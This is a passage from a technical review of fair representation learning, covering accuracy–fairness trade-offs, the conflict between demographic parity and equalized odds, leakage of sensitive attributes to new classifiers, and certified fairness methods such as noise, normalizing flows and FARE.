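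In the example, the earlier encoder with values "high", "middle" and "low" is at one end of the trade-off, where Z leaks nothing about S and keeps 0.693 bits about Y. At the other end, Z keeps all 0.993 bits about Y and leaks 0.067 bits about S. If B were only 5% of the population, H(S) would fall from 1 bit to 0.29, and the loss of information about Y would fall from 0.3 bits to 0.09. This loss is also an average over the population, so it can be small even when errors are concentrated in a minority.

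Randomization reaches the points in between. For each person, the encoder tosses a biased coin, uses one of two existing encoders accordingly, and releases the result together with the coin. If the coin picks the first encoder with probability u, then

I(Y;Z) = u·I(Y;Z₁) + (1 − u)·I(Y;Z₂)

and the same holds for S. The possible points therefore form a convex region. Releasing the coin avoids the loss of information that comes from averaging X with 1 − X. In the exam example, an even mixture of the two ends keeps 0.843 bits about Y and leaks 0.033 about S.

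*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) analyses trade-offs between the interests of decision-makers and those of the people they judge. It finds that randomizing decisions adds no new extreme solutions and helps only when the frontier of deterministic policies doesn't already have the curvature that the fairness measure implies.

Because the whole line between the two ends is reachable, any representation on the wrong side of it is suboptimal. This gives a test. A representation fails if

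I(S;Z)/I(S;Y) + H(Y | Z)/(δ·H(S)) > 1

On the Adult dataset, Zhao and colleagues estimated that a representation that reveals nothing about sex can keep at most 0.628 bits of information about income, while one that keeps all the information about income must reveal at least 0.037 bits about sex.

| Representation | Bits about income | Bits about sex |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression score | 0.170 | 0.103 |
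| Linear | 0.171 | 0.109 |
| Neural network | 0.216 | 0.092 |
| Neural network with adversary | 0.202 | 0.068 |

Both neural networks beat both simpler representations on each measure, so the simpler representations are clearly suboptimal. Zhao and colleagues conclude that all four representations are suboptimal, but this assumes that X determines Y. The uncertainty about income in the data is about 0.8 bits, and even the network without an adversary removed only about a quarter of it. Much of the distance from the frontier may be due to the limits of predicting income from census columns rather than to poor encoders. In the exam example, releasing X scores 2.7 on the test, although no encoder that sees only X could keep more information about Y. Zhao and colleagues extend their theory to noisy outcomes, but a fair test of a method needs a frontier that allows for the noise.

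When Y and S are numbers and accuracy means explained variance, they derive the full curve. If the correlation between Y and S is ρ ≥ 0 and Z explains a share α of the variance of S, with α at most ρ², then Z explains at most this share of the variance of Y:

(ρ√α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))²

The limit is exact if the features follow a normal distribution. With ρ = 0.3, a Z that explains none of S can explain at most 91% of Y. Allowing Z to explain 1% of S raises the limit to 96%, and allowing 9% raises it to 100%, so the limit falls fastest as the last trace of S is removed.

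### Frontiers estimated from data

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) distinguishes two limits on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The data-space frontier is the best trade-off an encoder can achieve from the input X. The label-space frontier is the best trade-off possible even if the label Y and the sensitive attribute S are known. Results between the two frontiers might be possible with more data, but results beyond the label-space frontier are impossible.

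They estimate both frontiers by training a neural network whose last layer has a closed-form solution, and repeating this for different weights on fairness. On photographs of celebrities, they predicted whether each person had high cheekbones while hiding sex and age. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, accuracy on the data-space frontier was about 20 points lower than on the label-space frontier when they allowed a lot of unfairness, and about 40 points lower when they allowed little. The label-space frontier stayed close to 100% because perfect predictions satisfy both criteria.

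The trade-off nearly disappeared on FairFace, a set of faces from seven racial groups, where the task was to predict sex. An adversarial method reached 92.5% accuracy with a parity gap of 6.1 points, while the estimated data-space solution reached 94.4% with a gap of 3.1 points. A method this far from the frontier can become both fairer and more accurate. Dehdashtian and colleagues also evaluated over 1,000 pretrained image models and found that most were far from the frontiers. A few beat the data-space frontier on FairFace, plausibly because they had trained on more data.

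These estimates could be too high or too low. Dehdashtian and colleagues fitted them to all the available examples and held none out for testing, which can make a frontier look better than it would on new data. They also had no guarantee that training found the best encoder, and they consider the estimates likely to be suboptimal. A model may therefore lie beyond the estimated data-space frontier because the estimate was too low, not because the model benefited from extra data.

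### When the labels are biased

All these results measure error against recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, a predictor's measured accuracy can fall as it becomes more correct. Suppose that 60% of each group is competent, but the examiners fail half of the competent people in group B. The recorded pass rates are then 60% and 30%, as before, and a predictor that matches the records perfectly rejects half of the competent people in group B. A predictor that accepts exactly the competent people satisfies parity and makes no mistakes, but it is counted as wrong on 30% of group B. Its joint error is therefore the minimum that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows.

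*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) reports a similar pattern in synthetic data, where the researchers knew the true outcomes. They distinguish a person's potential for a successful career from a biased stand-in such as university grades. Their fair model was less useful than an unfair one when measured against the stand-in, but about equally useful and much less discriminatory when measured against the true outcome. It still fell short of the best fair policy, perhaps because of noise in the data.

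The argument depends on how the records came about. The same records would result if only 30% of group B were competent and the examiners made no mistakes, and accepting 60% of B would then produce real errors. If the true rate in B were 45%, part of the gap would be bias, but the bound would still imply at least 15 points of true error. A synthetic experiment can't show which case applies to a real dataset, because its designers choose the true rates. That takes outside evidence, such as a second, blind marking of the exams.

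Even when the labels are biased and the true base rates are equal, a firm can satisfy parity with a lottery. If it accepts a random 60% of group B, it rejects 40% of the competent people and accepts 60% of the others. It is then wrong about 48% of the group, compared with 30% if it had followed the biased records.

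## Independence overall and independence within each outcome class

A data owner might want both marginal invariance, which guarantees demographic parity, and class-conditional invariance, which guarantees equalized odds. When base rates differ and the outcome is binary, only a useless representation can have both. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) derives this from an identity that also shows how much unfairness a useful representation must permit.

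### Where the difference between the groups comes from

Suppose Z is either 0 or 1, and define four differences:

- d is the share of group A with Z = 1 minus the share of group B with Z = 1.
- d₁ is the same difference among people who pass.
- d₀ is the same difference among people who fail.
- w is the predictive signal in group B, meaning the share of its passes with Z = 1 minus the share of its fails with Z = 1.

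If p_A and p_B are the base rates, then

d = p_A·d₁ + (1 − p_A)·d₀ + (p_A − p_B)·w

To derive this, we write the share of group A with Z = 1 as the weighted average p_A·P(Z = 1 | Y = 1, A) + (1 − p_A)·P(Z = 1 | Y = 0, A). We then replace the two probabilities with those of group B plus d₁ and d₀, respectively, and subtract group B's own weighted average. Group B's probabilities remain only in the last term, where their difference is multiplied by p_A − p_B.

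In the exam example with Z = X, d₁ and d₀ are zero, and the identity becomes 0.18 = 0.3 × 0.6. The encoder that changes 29% of group B's zeros to ones reduces d to zero by creating differences within each outcome class. Z is then 1 for 86% of the passes in B and 80% in A, and for 43% of the fails in B and 20% in A. The three terms are −0.035, −0.093 and 0.128, which sum to zero. A firm that hires everyone with Z = 1 hires the same share of each group, but among people who will fail, it hires those from B more than twice as often as those from A.

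If Z satisfies both invariances, then d, d₁ and d₀ are all zero, so (p_A − p_B)·w = 0. Because the base rates differ, w must be zero, which means Z is equally common among passes and fails. The same argument works for the probability of any event, so the impossibility holds for representations with any number of values.

For approximate invariance, let ε be the size of d and ρ the larger of the sizes of d₁ and d₀. The first two terms of the identity form a weighted average of d₁ and d₀, which cannot exceed ρ. Therefore

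|w| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_A − p_B|

Swapping the groups gives the same bound for the signal in group A. Releasing X has ε = 0.18 and ρ = 0, so the bound is 0.18/0.30 = 0.60, which equals the signal in X. Replacing X with a blank for a random half of people halves both the signal and the parity gap, so the encoder still meets the bound with equality. Matsui Smola and Smola use this construction to prove that the bound is attainable up to the largest signal that exact class-conditional invariance allows. They state the result in MMD, which for a binary decision reduces to these differences in rates, up to a common constant.

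They conclude that the theorem "closes the door on fair feature learning as usually posed". That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem doesn't rule out either of the two invariances alone, and many of the methods they cite aim for only one.

The theorem also requires a binary outcome. Suppose the exam has three grades. In group A, 40% get a distinction, 20% a pass and 40% a fail, while in group B the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. If Z is 1 for 90% of distinctions, 50% of passes and 10% of fails in both groups, it is 1 for half of each group. This Z satisfies both invariances and still predicts the grade. The example contradicts the statement by Parikh and colleagues that the conflict extends to more than two outcomes whenever base rates differ.

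Calibration conflicts with both criteria when the two groups have different base rates. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, but parity of the whole score distribution requires the two averages to be equal. Under equalized odds, calibration requires the average score among passes to exceed the average among fails by 1, which is possible only if the score is perfect. This conflict was behind a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, an algorithm that gives defendants in US courts a risk score for reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that the score was calibrated.

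### Checklists and frontiers

The theorem in the title of Matsui Smola and Smola's paper concerns lists of fairness criteria. Many criteria require that some function of X have the same average in both groups. If the groups' distributions differ, satisfying any finite list of such criteria still leaves another violated, namely the one for the function used to compute MMD, whose averages differ most. This nearly restates what it means for two distributions to differ. In simple cases, a short list is enough to ensure that the distributions match. With one mock exam, they match if both groups have the same share with X = 1.

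With the best choice of criteria, the worst-case remaining difference shrinks as a power of the number of criteria, under standard assumptions about the data, but never reaches zero. On COMPAS data, the actual remaining difference was too small to measure after only two criteria.

Matsui Smola and Smola also trained adversarial, variational and prototype encoders on Adult, COMPAS and Californian census data. Most results fell well below the bound, which none could exceed. Decision rules with a separate, partly random threshold for each group came much closer to it. Applying these rules requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and a vendor who receives only Z does not have that information.

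In all 30 combinations of dataset and data split, the strongest signal compatible with exact equalized odds matched the strongest signal that any threshold could achieve in the harder-to-predict group. Equalized odds therefore did not weaken prediction for that group, but the other group lost its extra accuracy.

### One adversary for each outcome

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, adapt adversarial training to class-conditional invariance. They train one adversary only on people with Y = 0 and another only on people with Y = 1, and each tries to predict the group from Z. The objective is

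min over encoder and predictor, max over adversaries, of BER(Ŷ, Y) − λ·[BER₀(Ŝ, S) + BER₁(Ŝ, S)]

BER, the balanced error rate, is the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, so it gives both classes equal weight however rare one is. The subscripts show the outcome of the people each adversary trains on. Because error rates are hard to minimise directly, Zhao and colleagues train with log loss and weight each class by the inverse of its frequency.

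If the adversaries bring d₁ and d₀ to zero, every predictor trained on the representation satisfies equalized odds. Its parity gap then equals the base-rate gap times the difference between its true and false positive rates. That difference is at most 1, so the parity gap never exceeds the base-rate gap.

Equalized odds doesn't by itself make the groups' total error rates equal. Zhao and colleagues show that the gap in total error equals the gap in base rates times the difference between the false-positive and false-negative rates. In the exam example, the predictor Ŷ = X has false-positive and false-negative rates of 20%, so the total error rate is 20% in both groups. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 40%, the total error rate would be 28% in A and 19% in B.

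They compared the method with an ordinary network, Edwards and Storkey's adversary, Madras and colleagues' version for equalized odds, and a variant of their own method that didn't use balanced errors in the prediction loss. On Adult, the other methods left a difference of about 12 points between men's and women's error rates. With a very large λ, the new method reduced this difference almost to zero, but the sum of the groups' errors rose considerably. Only a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, so giving both classes equal weight leads to many more mistakes on the low-income majority. On COMPAS, where the outcomes are nearly balanced, every fair method lost accuracy as λ grew, and the new one lost the least.

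### What each kind of alignment did to real data

Parikh and colleagues compared the two invariances directly. They used five tabular datasets, each in four versions: one with the natural base rates, one with equal base rates, and two in which they removed 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. Their encoder was Fair Normalizing Flows, an invertible method from Balunović and colleagues. They did 1,800 runs, varying the encoder's strength, size, input features and random seed, and including ordinary training (ERM) for comparison. Another 60 runs on chest X-rays also included adversarial and MMD encoders.

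The conflict was clearest on a Dutch census dataset of 60,420 people, where the task was to predict who had a high-level occupation while hiding sex. After the researchers removed half of the women with high-level occupations, 20% of women and 62% of men in the training data had one.

| | ERM | Marginal alignment | Class-conditional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for occupation | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
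| Parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Best probe's AUROC for sex | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Best probe's AUROC for sex, within an outcome | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

After marginal alignment, sex was almost unrecoverable across the whole population, but a probe restricted to people with the same outcome recovered it slightly better than before. Marginal alignment also widened the gap between the sexes in the share of positive predictions that were correct, from 0.27 to 0.63. Class-conditional alignment barely reduced accuracy but left most of the parity gap.

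Part of the loss of accuracy came from aligning the whole representation. When Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final score on the Dutch data, AUROC was 0.81 instead of 0.71. The parity gap was again about 0.01, and the equalized-odds gap was still 0.26.

Results on other datasets were less clear-cut. Class-conditional alignment raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28 on Communities & Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities, but one of the test groups had fewer than 80 cases and the results varied a lot with the random seed. Marginal alignment lowered the gap from 0.15 to 0.11 on COMPAS and roughly halved it on both X-ray tasks, while AUROC fell by 0.01. The identity permits these reductions. The ordinary X-ray models encoded sex strongly even among patients with the same diagnosis, so much of that information could be removed before the two invariances came into conflict.

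Some of these numbers should be treated with caution, partly because invariance was approximate in every experiment. Parikh and colleagues report an equalized-odds gap of 0.08 for class-conditional alignment on Adult in their summary, but gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 in their list of individual runs. On the Dutch data, the individual runs are also less favourable than the summary, with gaps of 0.06 to 0.07. The results also depend on the classification threshold. Most use the threshold that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. With a threshold of 0.5, the equalized-odds gap after marginal alignment on Adult was 0.06 instead of 0.40, because the model then predicted few positives in either group. On the Dutch data, the gap was still 0.22 at that threshold.

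### When base rates change

An encoder that satisfies marginal invariance in one population may not satisfy it in another. Suppose group B's pass rate rises from 30% to 60%, while the distribution of mock results stays the same among those who pass and among those who fail. The encoder that changes 29% of group B's zeros to ones now outputs Z = 1 for 69% of B and 56% of A, because it was built to offset a disadvantage that no longer exists. An encoder that releases X unchanged still satisfies equalized odds, and its parity gap disappears.

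Parikh and colleagues proved that class-conditional invariance always holds after a change of this kind. They also trained encoders on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal base rates. With marginal alignment, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional alignment, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, but the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

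The guarantee requires that the features of people with a given outcome stay the same, which may not hold in practice. If doctors adopt a wider definition of a disease, the base rate rises, but the new cases may be milder and look different on an X-ray. Also, if positive cases are usually more advanced in one group than in another, class-conditional invariance gives the same representation to patients who are not equally ill.

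### When the test data share the bias

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask whether hiding S can make predictions more accurate. They divide an input into features caused by the patient's true condition and features caused by group membership. In a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, the lesion belongs to the condition and the surrounding skin colour to the group. They call data unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label once the condition features are known. This can fail in three ways:

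- **Presentation:** the same condition looks different in different groups, perhaps because doctors diagnose one group later.
- **Prevalence:** the condition is more common in one group.
- **Annotation:** doctors label the same condition differently in different groups.

Their main proof covers test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. In it, they call a fair representation effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it keeps everything in the input that predicts the label.

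1. Ordinary training is assumed to use exactly the features that help prediction. It therefore keeps group information only if the training data are biased, so effectiveness requires biased training data.
2. A fair representation can use only the condition features. To be harmless, it needs test data in which the group features add nothing, which means unbiased test data.
3. If the two distributions are the same, they can't be both biased and unbiased, so no representation is both effective and harmless.

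Step 2 is not true in general, because an encoder can use group features to hide the group. Balunović and colleagues' encoder does this by reversing the signs of one group's coordinates, and it predicts the label almost perfectly. A weaker conclusion still holds, because no encoder can add information about Y. Hiding S therefore can't improve on the best unconstrained predictor for data from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it might help when training data is limited, by preventing overfitting.

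They tested the argument in 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, covering eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. When training and test data came from the same distribution, models with an adversarial encoder were about as accurate as ordinarily trained models, or less accurate, for both groups in every combination.

Next they biased the training data for one group by blurring the images of half of its positive cases, removing half of those cases, or relabelling half of them as negative. They tested on the unaltered data. Hiding S helped only when the bias came from blurring and a classifier could easily tell the groups apart, in which case it improved accuracy for the group with the blurred images. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, hiding S made predictions substantially worse for both, possibly because the encoder could remove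 group information only by damaging features of the disease. A class-conditional encoder showed the same pattern.

### Reasons to prefer marginal invariance

Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal invariance to class-conditional invariance, at least when labels are available. They accept that marginal invariance can be useful when a new domain has no labels, because class-conditional alignment requires Y for every training example. Using a separate adversary for each outcome class also ties the representation to one task.

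Privacy is another reason to prefer overall independence. On the Dutch data, a probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.68 after class-conditional alignment, so a vendor could still guess a person's sex fairly well. The choice also depends on the setting. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice and equal selection rates in hiring.

The most serious argument is that the labels may be untrustworthy. In the earlier case, 60% of each group is competent and examiners fail half of the competent people in group B. Suppose the mock exam predicts competence equally well in both groups, with X = 1 for 80% of competent people and 20% of the others. X is then 1 for 56% of each group, so it satisfies both marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance with respect to true competence. But among people whom the examiners failed, X is 1 for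 20% in group A and 46% in group B. An encoder required to be invariant within each recorded outcome would have to remove this difference, although it exists only because the examiners failed competent people in B.

This argument favours marginal invariance only if the true base rates are close to equal, which can't be determined from the biased records. Jones and colleagues partly tested the argument in their relabelling experiment by training on corrupted labels and evaluating on the originals, and hiding S brought little benefit. But they treated the original labels as correct and measured accuracy, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where every available label has the same bias.

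## Whether the hidden attribute stays hidden from new adversaries

An encoder that defeats its training adversary may still leak S to a classifier trained later. Balunović and colleagues attacked three adversarial encoders meant to hide sex in the Adult dataset. They used a network with three layers of 200 units against the encoder of Madras and colleagues, whose training adversary had one layer of 8 units. For the other two encoders, simple preprocessing of Z was enough. Each accuracy for sex is the average of the accuracy on men and the accuracy on women, so guessing gives 50%.

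| Encoder | Accuracy on income | Accuracy on sex, training adversary | Accuracy on sex, new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| Madras and colleagues | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% |

The encoder that looked perfect in training leaked the most.

A new adversary can succeed without being stronger than the one used in training. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) gave both the same architecture. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise gender and hide race, the new adversary identified race 53% of the time. It reached 62% when the model was trained without an adversary, and always guessing the largest group would have scored 43%. The new adversary's accuracy on the censored representations rose from 53% to 59% when it first learned to translate them into uncensored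 ones. On tweets, hiding the author lowered the model's accuracy at its main task, predicting the author's age, from 76% to 58%, but lowered the new adversary's accuracy at identifying the author only from 38% to 34%.

Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race. An attacker could still use these classifiers' representations to tell four races apart with about 61% accuracy. Adversarial training couldn't have prevented this, because an adversary can't learn to predict an attribute that never varies in its training data.

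Their conclusion that censoring cannot suppress such information is broader than their own results support. On photographs of places, Moyer and colleagues' penalty cut the attacker's accuracy at identifying the scene type from 31% to 2.3%, close to the 1.4% from guessing. Accuracy at the main task, telling indoor from outdoor scenes, fell by less than two percentage points.

### Layers that lose no information

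*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect leaks. Suppose a deterministic encoder receives only X and has one-to-one layers, so different inputs always give different outputs. Then I(Z;S) = I(X;S), however many layers the encoder has.

1. Each value of X corresponds to exactly one value of Z, which has the same probability. The entropies are therefore equal: H(Z) = H(X).
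2. The same is true of the pairs, so H(Z,S) = H(X,S).
3. Since I(Z;S) = H(Z) + H(S) − H(Z,S), replacing Z by X leaves the result unchanged.

For continuous data, the result follows from the data-processing inequality. The inequality applies in both directions here because anyone who knows the encoder can compute Z from X and X from Z.

The theorem is sound, but ordinary networks don't always meet its main condition. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and applies a function such as tanh to each coordinate. Tanh is one-to-one, but the whole layer may not be. Cerrato and colleagues wrongly claim that it is, even when it has fewer outputs than inputs. In the version of the exam example with two mock exams, an encoder with the single output tanh(x₁ − x₂) gives zero both for people who passed both exams and for people who failed both. As shown earlier,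 merging these two cases removes the entire leak of 0.035 bits. For continuous data that fill the input space, a layer with fewer outputs than inputs is never one-to-one.

With discrete data, however, the weights have to be exactly right. If the output is tanh(x₁ + w·x₂), the leak is zero when w = −1, 0.024 bits when w = 0, and the full 0.035 bits for every other w. Because the leak stays constant as w approaches −1, gradient descent can't use it to find that value. Cerrato and colleagues point out more generally that mutual information is piecewise constant with discrete data and therefore hard to optimise. At w = −0.999, the outputs for people who passed both exams and people who failed both differ by only a thousandth, but that difference causes the whole leak. Training can thus make S much harder to read from Z without removing any information about S.

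The theorem also doesn't apply in several other cases. The common ReLU function turns every negative number into zero, so it isn't one-to-one. Computers also round, so in 32-bit arithmetic the sigmoid function returns exactly 1 for every input above about 17. Adding random noise or rounding Z coarsely can remove information too. The theorem also excludes encoders that receive S, which can use a different one-to-one map for each group and make the groups' distributions coincide.

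### An automated search for leaks

To find out how much an attacker can recover in practice, Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German, a bank's marketing records, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. For each method and dataset, they followed the same procedure:

1. Split the data at random, and use two thirds to find the best of 100 settings for predicting Y with no fairness penalty.
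2. Retrain the model with the loss (1 − γ)·L_Y + γ·L_fair, for values of γ from 0 to 1.
3. Freeze the model and take the output of its second-to-last layer as Z.
4. Run a program that searches for the best preprocessing, classifier and settings for predicting S from Z, and test the result on the remaining third.

They repeated this on 15 random splits, for a total of about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 fits by the search program. In the paper's plots, the search did little better than chance at high γ for four methods: the VFAE, the method of Moyer and colleagues, and two versions of a network whose units output only 0 or 1, one random and one deterministic. It stayed well above chance at many or all values of γ for the other four: an adversarial encoder, a network with an MMD penalty, an encoder built from normalizing flows, and LFR. The LFR software they used returned continuous values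 with no randomness, although Cerrato and colleagues read the original paper as describing a random choice of prototype.

The deterministic network with binary outputs suggests that coarse rounding can hide S without randomness. One-to-one layers can't fully explain the leaks, because an adversarial encoder with ReLU units, which aren't one-to-one, also failed to remove S consistently. The methods that leaked less may also have kept less information of every kind. When γ = 1, the loss doesn't depend on Y, so an encoder can reduce an adversary to chance accuracy on S by discarding everything. The deterministic methods were also generally more accurate at predicting Y.

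These differences were barely visible in the decisions, since all eight methods offered roughly the same trade-off between accuracy and parity on most datasets. On COMPAS, the adversarial encoder had the best trade-off, but its representations still revealed ethnicity.

Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor can produce this appearance of fairness when S and Y are correlated. In the exam example with Z = X, suppose a predictor accepts 60% of people with X = 1 and 40% of the rest. Its parity gap is 0.18 × 0.2 = 3.6 points, but it is wrong 44% of the time, and Z still reveals as much about S as X does. A vendor who trains a better predictor on the same Z reduces the error to 20% but raises the gap to 18 points. A small parity gap in one predictor's decisions is therefore poor evidence that Z is safe to release.

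### Why a finite sample is not enough

A data owner can try to prove a limit that holds for all attackers instead of testing them one at a time. This limit, called a certificate, is a number T such that no predictor built on Z has a parity gap larger than T. The smallest valid T is the total variation distance between the groups' representations, but the owner has to estimate it from a sample.

*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) shows that for some encoders, no sample of a realistic size is enough to certify that the representation Z hides a person's group. Suppose Z has K equally likely values, and one coin flip per value decides whether everyone with that value belongs to group A or group B. Anyone who knows the results of the flips can identify every person's group from Z. An auditor with a sample of n people knows the results only for the values in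 the sample, and a new person's value is missing from it with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With a million values and 10,000 people, that probability is 99%, so the auditor detects almost no leak even though Z fully determines the group. A one-to-one encoder of continuous data has the same problem because its output can take infinitely many values. To get a certificate, the owner must restrict the encoder or know more about the data.

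### Adding noise

Gitiaux and Rangwala restrict the encoder by adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of its output. This erases small differences rather than just making them hard to find. If the encoder in the exam example releases X/1000 plus noise with σ = 0.1, the total variation distance falls from 0.18 to about 0.0007, and rescaling the output cannot raise it again.

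Noise also lets the auditor estimate each group's distribution. Each person's Z follows a normal distribution centred on the encoder's output before noise, so the auditor estimates a group's density by averaging these distributions over the group's members in the sample. For any z, the auditor guesses the group with the higher density. This auditor's parity gap is the certificate. During training, the encoder can directly minimise an estimate of the gap along with the error in reconstructing X, so it doesn't need an adversary.

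If no output of the encoder is further than r from zero before the noise, the auditor's gap falls short of the true distance by at most

2·exp(r²/2σ²)·(1/√n_A + 1/√n_B)

on average over samples, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people from each group. The bound holds for any distribution of the data and any number of dimensions. With 10,000 people from each group, it is 7 points when σ = r and 30 points when σ = r/2. When σ = r/3 it exceeds 100 points and says nothing. In their comparison of accuracy and fairness on Adult, Gitiaux and Rangwala used σ = 0.015, for which the bound is informative only if r is below about 0.04. The evidence that small amounts of noise help is therefore mostly experimental.

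They tested the method on two synthetic datasets. The first contained points on two rolled-up sheets, with one sheet for each group. The second contained images, and the encoder had to hide which shape each image showed. After training, they froze each encoder and trained a new network to predict S. Each result is the median of 100 runs.

| Data | Encoder | Gap found by training auditor | Gap found by new network |
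|---|---|---|---|
| Sheets | Adversary with log loss | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Sheets | Adversary comparing group averages | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Sheets | Added noise | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Shapes | Adversary with log loss | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Shapes | Adversary comparing group averages | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Shapes | Added noise | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Noise made the auditor far more reliable, although the new network still found a somewhat larger gap. It also raised the reconstruction error on the sheets from at most 0.09 to 1.19, but didn't change the error on the shapes. On Adult, income predictions were slightly less accurate than with adversarial training at some levels of parity and slightly more accurate at others.

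A bound on the average over samples gives only weak assurance about the one sample an owner has. By Markov's inequality, the shortfall exceeds 20 times the bound in at most 5% of samples, but that factor of 20 makes the guarantee useless unless the sample is very large. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) slightly overstates the problem when it says that such a bound gives no assurance about a single sample.

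### Exact densities

Fair Normalizing Flows, the method of Balunović and colleagues, avoids the sampling problem by assuming that the owner knows the density of X in each group. A normalizing flow is a neural network built from invertible steps, and the method trains a separate one, f_A or f_B, for each group. The density of Z in group A then has an exact formula:

log p(z | A) = log p(x | A) + log |det ∂x/∂z|, where x = f_A⁻¹(z)

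The last term corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around x. Training minimises the sum of the two KL divergences between the groups, together with the loss for predicting Y. It can't minimise the total variation distance directly, because the best attacker's yes-or-no guesses have no useful gradient, but the square of that distance is at most a quarter of the sum of the two divergences.

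The owner can then calculate the best guess an attacker could make from any z and measure its success on a sample. With about 87,000 people from each group, the sampling error is below one point with 95% confidence.

For categorical data, the best one-to-one encoder needs no training. The owner ranks the values of X by how common they are in each group and gives values of equal rank the same Z. In the exam example, the most common value is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, so Z = X in group A and Z = 1 − X in group B. Z is 1 for 56% of A and 62% of B, and the distance falls from 0.18 to 0.06. But Z = 1 means a pass in one group and a fail in the other. The final pass rate is 46% among people with Z = 1 and 44% among the rest, so Z is almost useless for prediction. Balunović and colleagues reduce this damage by adding a second version of the encoder, which matches values only if they have the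 same predicted outcome. In the example, this version returns Z = X. The encoder picks one of the two versions at random, with a probability that the owner sets.

On Adult, the certificate limited every attacker to 61.1% accuracy, and a trained network reached 59.6%. Accuracy at predicting income was 84.4%, compared with about 86% for the three adversarial encoders. On Health, the parity gap fell from 0.39 to 0.08 for a loss of 3.9% in accuracy. Densities are hard to estimate for data with many features, so Balunović and colleagues dropped some features before training, and on Health this alone lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 76.1%. On Communities & Crime, reducing the distance from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%.

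The certificate depends on accurate density estimates. If each estimated density is within ε/2 of the true one in total variation, the true distance between the groups is at most ε larger than the certified one, but an owner usually can't calculate ε. Balunović and colleagues suggest that regulators could set rules for density estimation. The networks they trained as attackers stayed within the certified limits, which supports their estimates but doesn't prove them accurate. Parikh and colleagues provide some independent evidence, since their probes recovered little about sex from these flows on Adult.

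### A finite set of cells

Jovanović and colleagues' method, FARE, needs no densities because its encoder has only a small number of possible outputs. The encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into k cells and gives everyone in a cell the same Z. When it grows, the tree chooses splits that minimise

(1 − γ)·G_Y + γ·(0.5 − G_S)

Here G is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one class in a cell. G is 0 when everyone in the cell belongs to the same class and 0.5 when the classes are evenly mixed. The tree is therefore built to produce cells in which people have similar outcomes but come from both groups.

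With k cells, the best attacker's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, is a sum over the cells:

Σ_i P(cell i) × max[P(A | cell i)/2P(A), P(B | cell i)/2P(B)]

The certificate replaces the unknown probabilities in this sum with safe limits.

1. The training data give lower confidence limits for P(A) and P(B).
2. A second sample, which the tree has never seen, gives upper limits for each group's share of each cell. Together with the first step, this limits the attacker's accuracy within each cell.
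3. A third sample shows how common the cells are. The owner averages the limits from step 2 over the people in it and adds a margin for sampling error.
4. If the result is S*, the certificate is T = 2S* − 1.

The chances of error in the first three steps add up to 5%, so T holds with at least 95% confidence. It covers every classifier, whatever the shape of the data, but assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same population as the people to whom the vendor will apply a predictor.

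The exam example with Z = X has two cells and a true distance of 0.18. If the samples match the population exactly and each step gets a third of the 5%, the certificate is about 0.41 with 1,000 people in each sample, 0.25 with 10,000 and 0.20 with 100,000. Using more cells would keep more information about X but loosen the limits, because each cell would have fewer people.

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on Health and on US census data. Its best accuracy was at most 1.5 points lower than that of a network trained on the raw data. With one encoder for Health, a classifier reached 79.3% accuracy with a parity gap of 26.2 points, and the certificate was 39.1 points. They trained 24 other classifiers on the same representations, including 12 trained to be as unfair as possible. Some had gaps larger than 26.2 points, but none exceeded the certificate. Greater fairness required much coarser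 cells. With only six cells for the whole US census dataset, the gap was half a point and accuracy was 75.1%.

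## Whether a fair representation stays fair on new tasks

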